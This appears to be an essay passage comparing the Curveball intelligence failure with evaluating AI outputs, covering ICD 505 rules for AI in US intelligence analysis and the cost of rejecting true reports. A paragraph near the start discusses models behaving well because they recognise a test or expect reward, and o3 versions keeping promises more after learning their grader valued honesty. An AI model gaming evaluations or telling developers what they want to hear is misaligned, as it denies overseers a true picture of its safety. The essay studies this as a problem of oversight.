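An intelligence judgment about a secret programme may be extremely hard to check. Nobody could prove from outside Iraq that it had no mobile biological weapons plants, and the Iraq Survey Group settled the question only after an invasion. But such judgments often contain smaller claims that are much easier to test. A UN team needed only an afternoon at Djerf al-Nadaf to see that trucks could not have used the building as Curveball had described. An analyst who cannot check a claim directly should therefore ask what else would have to be true if it were correct, and look for a part she can test without the source's help.

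The same approach helps only a little when an AI model is the source for the claim that it is safe. A proof checker needs an exact statement, and nobody has written one that captures what people mean by a safe model. An expert can easily see whether the formal statement of most theorems is the right one, but writing the right statement of safety would be most of the problem.

Developers can test parts of the claim, for instance by watching how the model behaves when it has a chance to cheat. Such tests are evidence, but developers have to allow for the possibility that the model behaves well because it expects a reward or recognises the test. Versions of OpenAI's o3, for example, kept a promise far more often after learning that their grader valued honesty. The model's own assurance adds little. A safe model and one that has learned what its developers want to hear would both give it, so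 *q* in the probability model is close to 1. A developer who relies on one model to assess another has the same difficulty if the two share blind spots.

### Current rules for AI in intelligence analysis

American intelligence agencies have extended some of their rules about human sources to AI. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes staff "responsible and accountable" for any analysis or decision they derive from AI. Staff must be able to challenge and reject a model's findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. They must also audit their models, list them in a central registry, and keep a record, as far as practicable, that links the data going into a model to its output. The directive requires agencies to design AI so that staff can follow the standards on analysis and sourcing.

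A label that stays with the text would have helped in Birmingham, where a Copilot answer went into a police report as an ordinary sentence. But the directive has two large exceptions. An agency may leave out the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect its sources and methods, and those reasons come up constantly in intelligence work. Most of the directive also does not apply to free public AI tools that staff lawfully use on the same terms as the public, so an analyst who asks such a chatbot a question may not have to label the answer.

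Federal News Network reports that a separate standard from December 2024 sets out how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reporting, including the output of generative models, and how they should describe whether a source is credible. Under the standard, agencies should also share as little unevaluated open-source data as possible.

Readers can learn from a citation that a claim came from a model, which is more than Birmingham's advisory group knew. They also need to know how often the model is right about similar questions. An officer can describe a human source's record of past reports, and the nearest equivalent for a model would be its results on similar questions with known answers. The continuing tests that ICD 505 requires could supply some of these results. There may be no good set of test questions about a foreign leader's intentions, and an honest description of the model's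 reliability on such a question would be close to an F, the grade for a source whose reliability cannot be judged.

Nobody settled who was responsible for checking Curveball. Under ICD 505, the person who uses an AI's finding cannot shift that responsibility to the model. This is an improvement, but it does not give an analyst the time or means to check.

The article *ai and expertise*, published in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. An analyst who relies on a model delegates some of that work again, adding another step to an already long chain. The president then depends on an analyst who may not know how the model reached its answer, much as Powell depended on analysts who had never met Curveball.

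In June 2026, President Trump directed the agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping it controllable and preserving clear lines of accountability (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes CIA Director John Ratcliffe as saying that the agency could not "afford to wait for a risk-free approach". Ratcliffe is right that no such approach exists, and the CIA's human sources have never been risk-free either. But an agency that plans to correct its course has to notice its errors, and in 2003 and 2004 the CIA's managers were slow to accept the correction even from their own analysts.

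### The cost of rejecting true reports

A general instruction to trust informants less would have given the agencies another reason to ignore Bassil Latif, who said there were no germ trucks. The analysts who believed Curveball were already very suspicious of Iraqi officials, and the CIA tended to dismiss anyone who denied that the programmes existed. Yet Latif and Hussein Kamil, who told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, were both right, at least on the central point.

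People can also be too quick to reject what an AI says. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. A known-answer test is reliable only if the known answers are correct. If the researchers had assumed that the model was wrong whenever it disagreed with an expert, they would have underrated it and kept the experts' mistakes.

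They found those mistakes by investigating the disagreement instead of assuming the more trusted party was right. WINPAC's analysts had the same kind of disagreement in 2001, between Curveball's account and a photograph of a wall, and could have treated it as the most useful information in the file.

A total ban on unverified sources would discard useful information. An agency that accepted only informants its own officers could question would lose most of what its allies collect. West Midlands Police stopped using AI for intelligence work after the Maccabi report, which prevents another invented match but also gives up anything useful the software might have found. A mathematician who threw out all of OpenAI's manuscripts because of one sign error would discard 719 papers to avoid three that the company had already withdrawn.

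How much proof a report needs depends on the action it is used to justify. Suppose ignoring a real mobile weapons plant would be nine times as bad as searching an innocent warehouse. A search then makes sense whenever the probability of finding a plant is above 10 percent. If invading a country over plants that do not exist would be four times as bad as leaving real ones alone, an invasion needs a probability above 80 percent. These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but the same report can easily justify a search without coming close to justifying a war. Even an informant graded F3 had given the UN inspectors a good reason to visit Djerf al-Nadaf.
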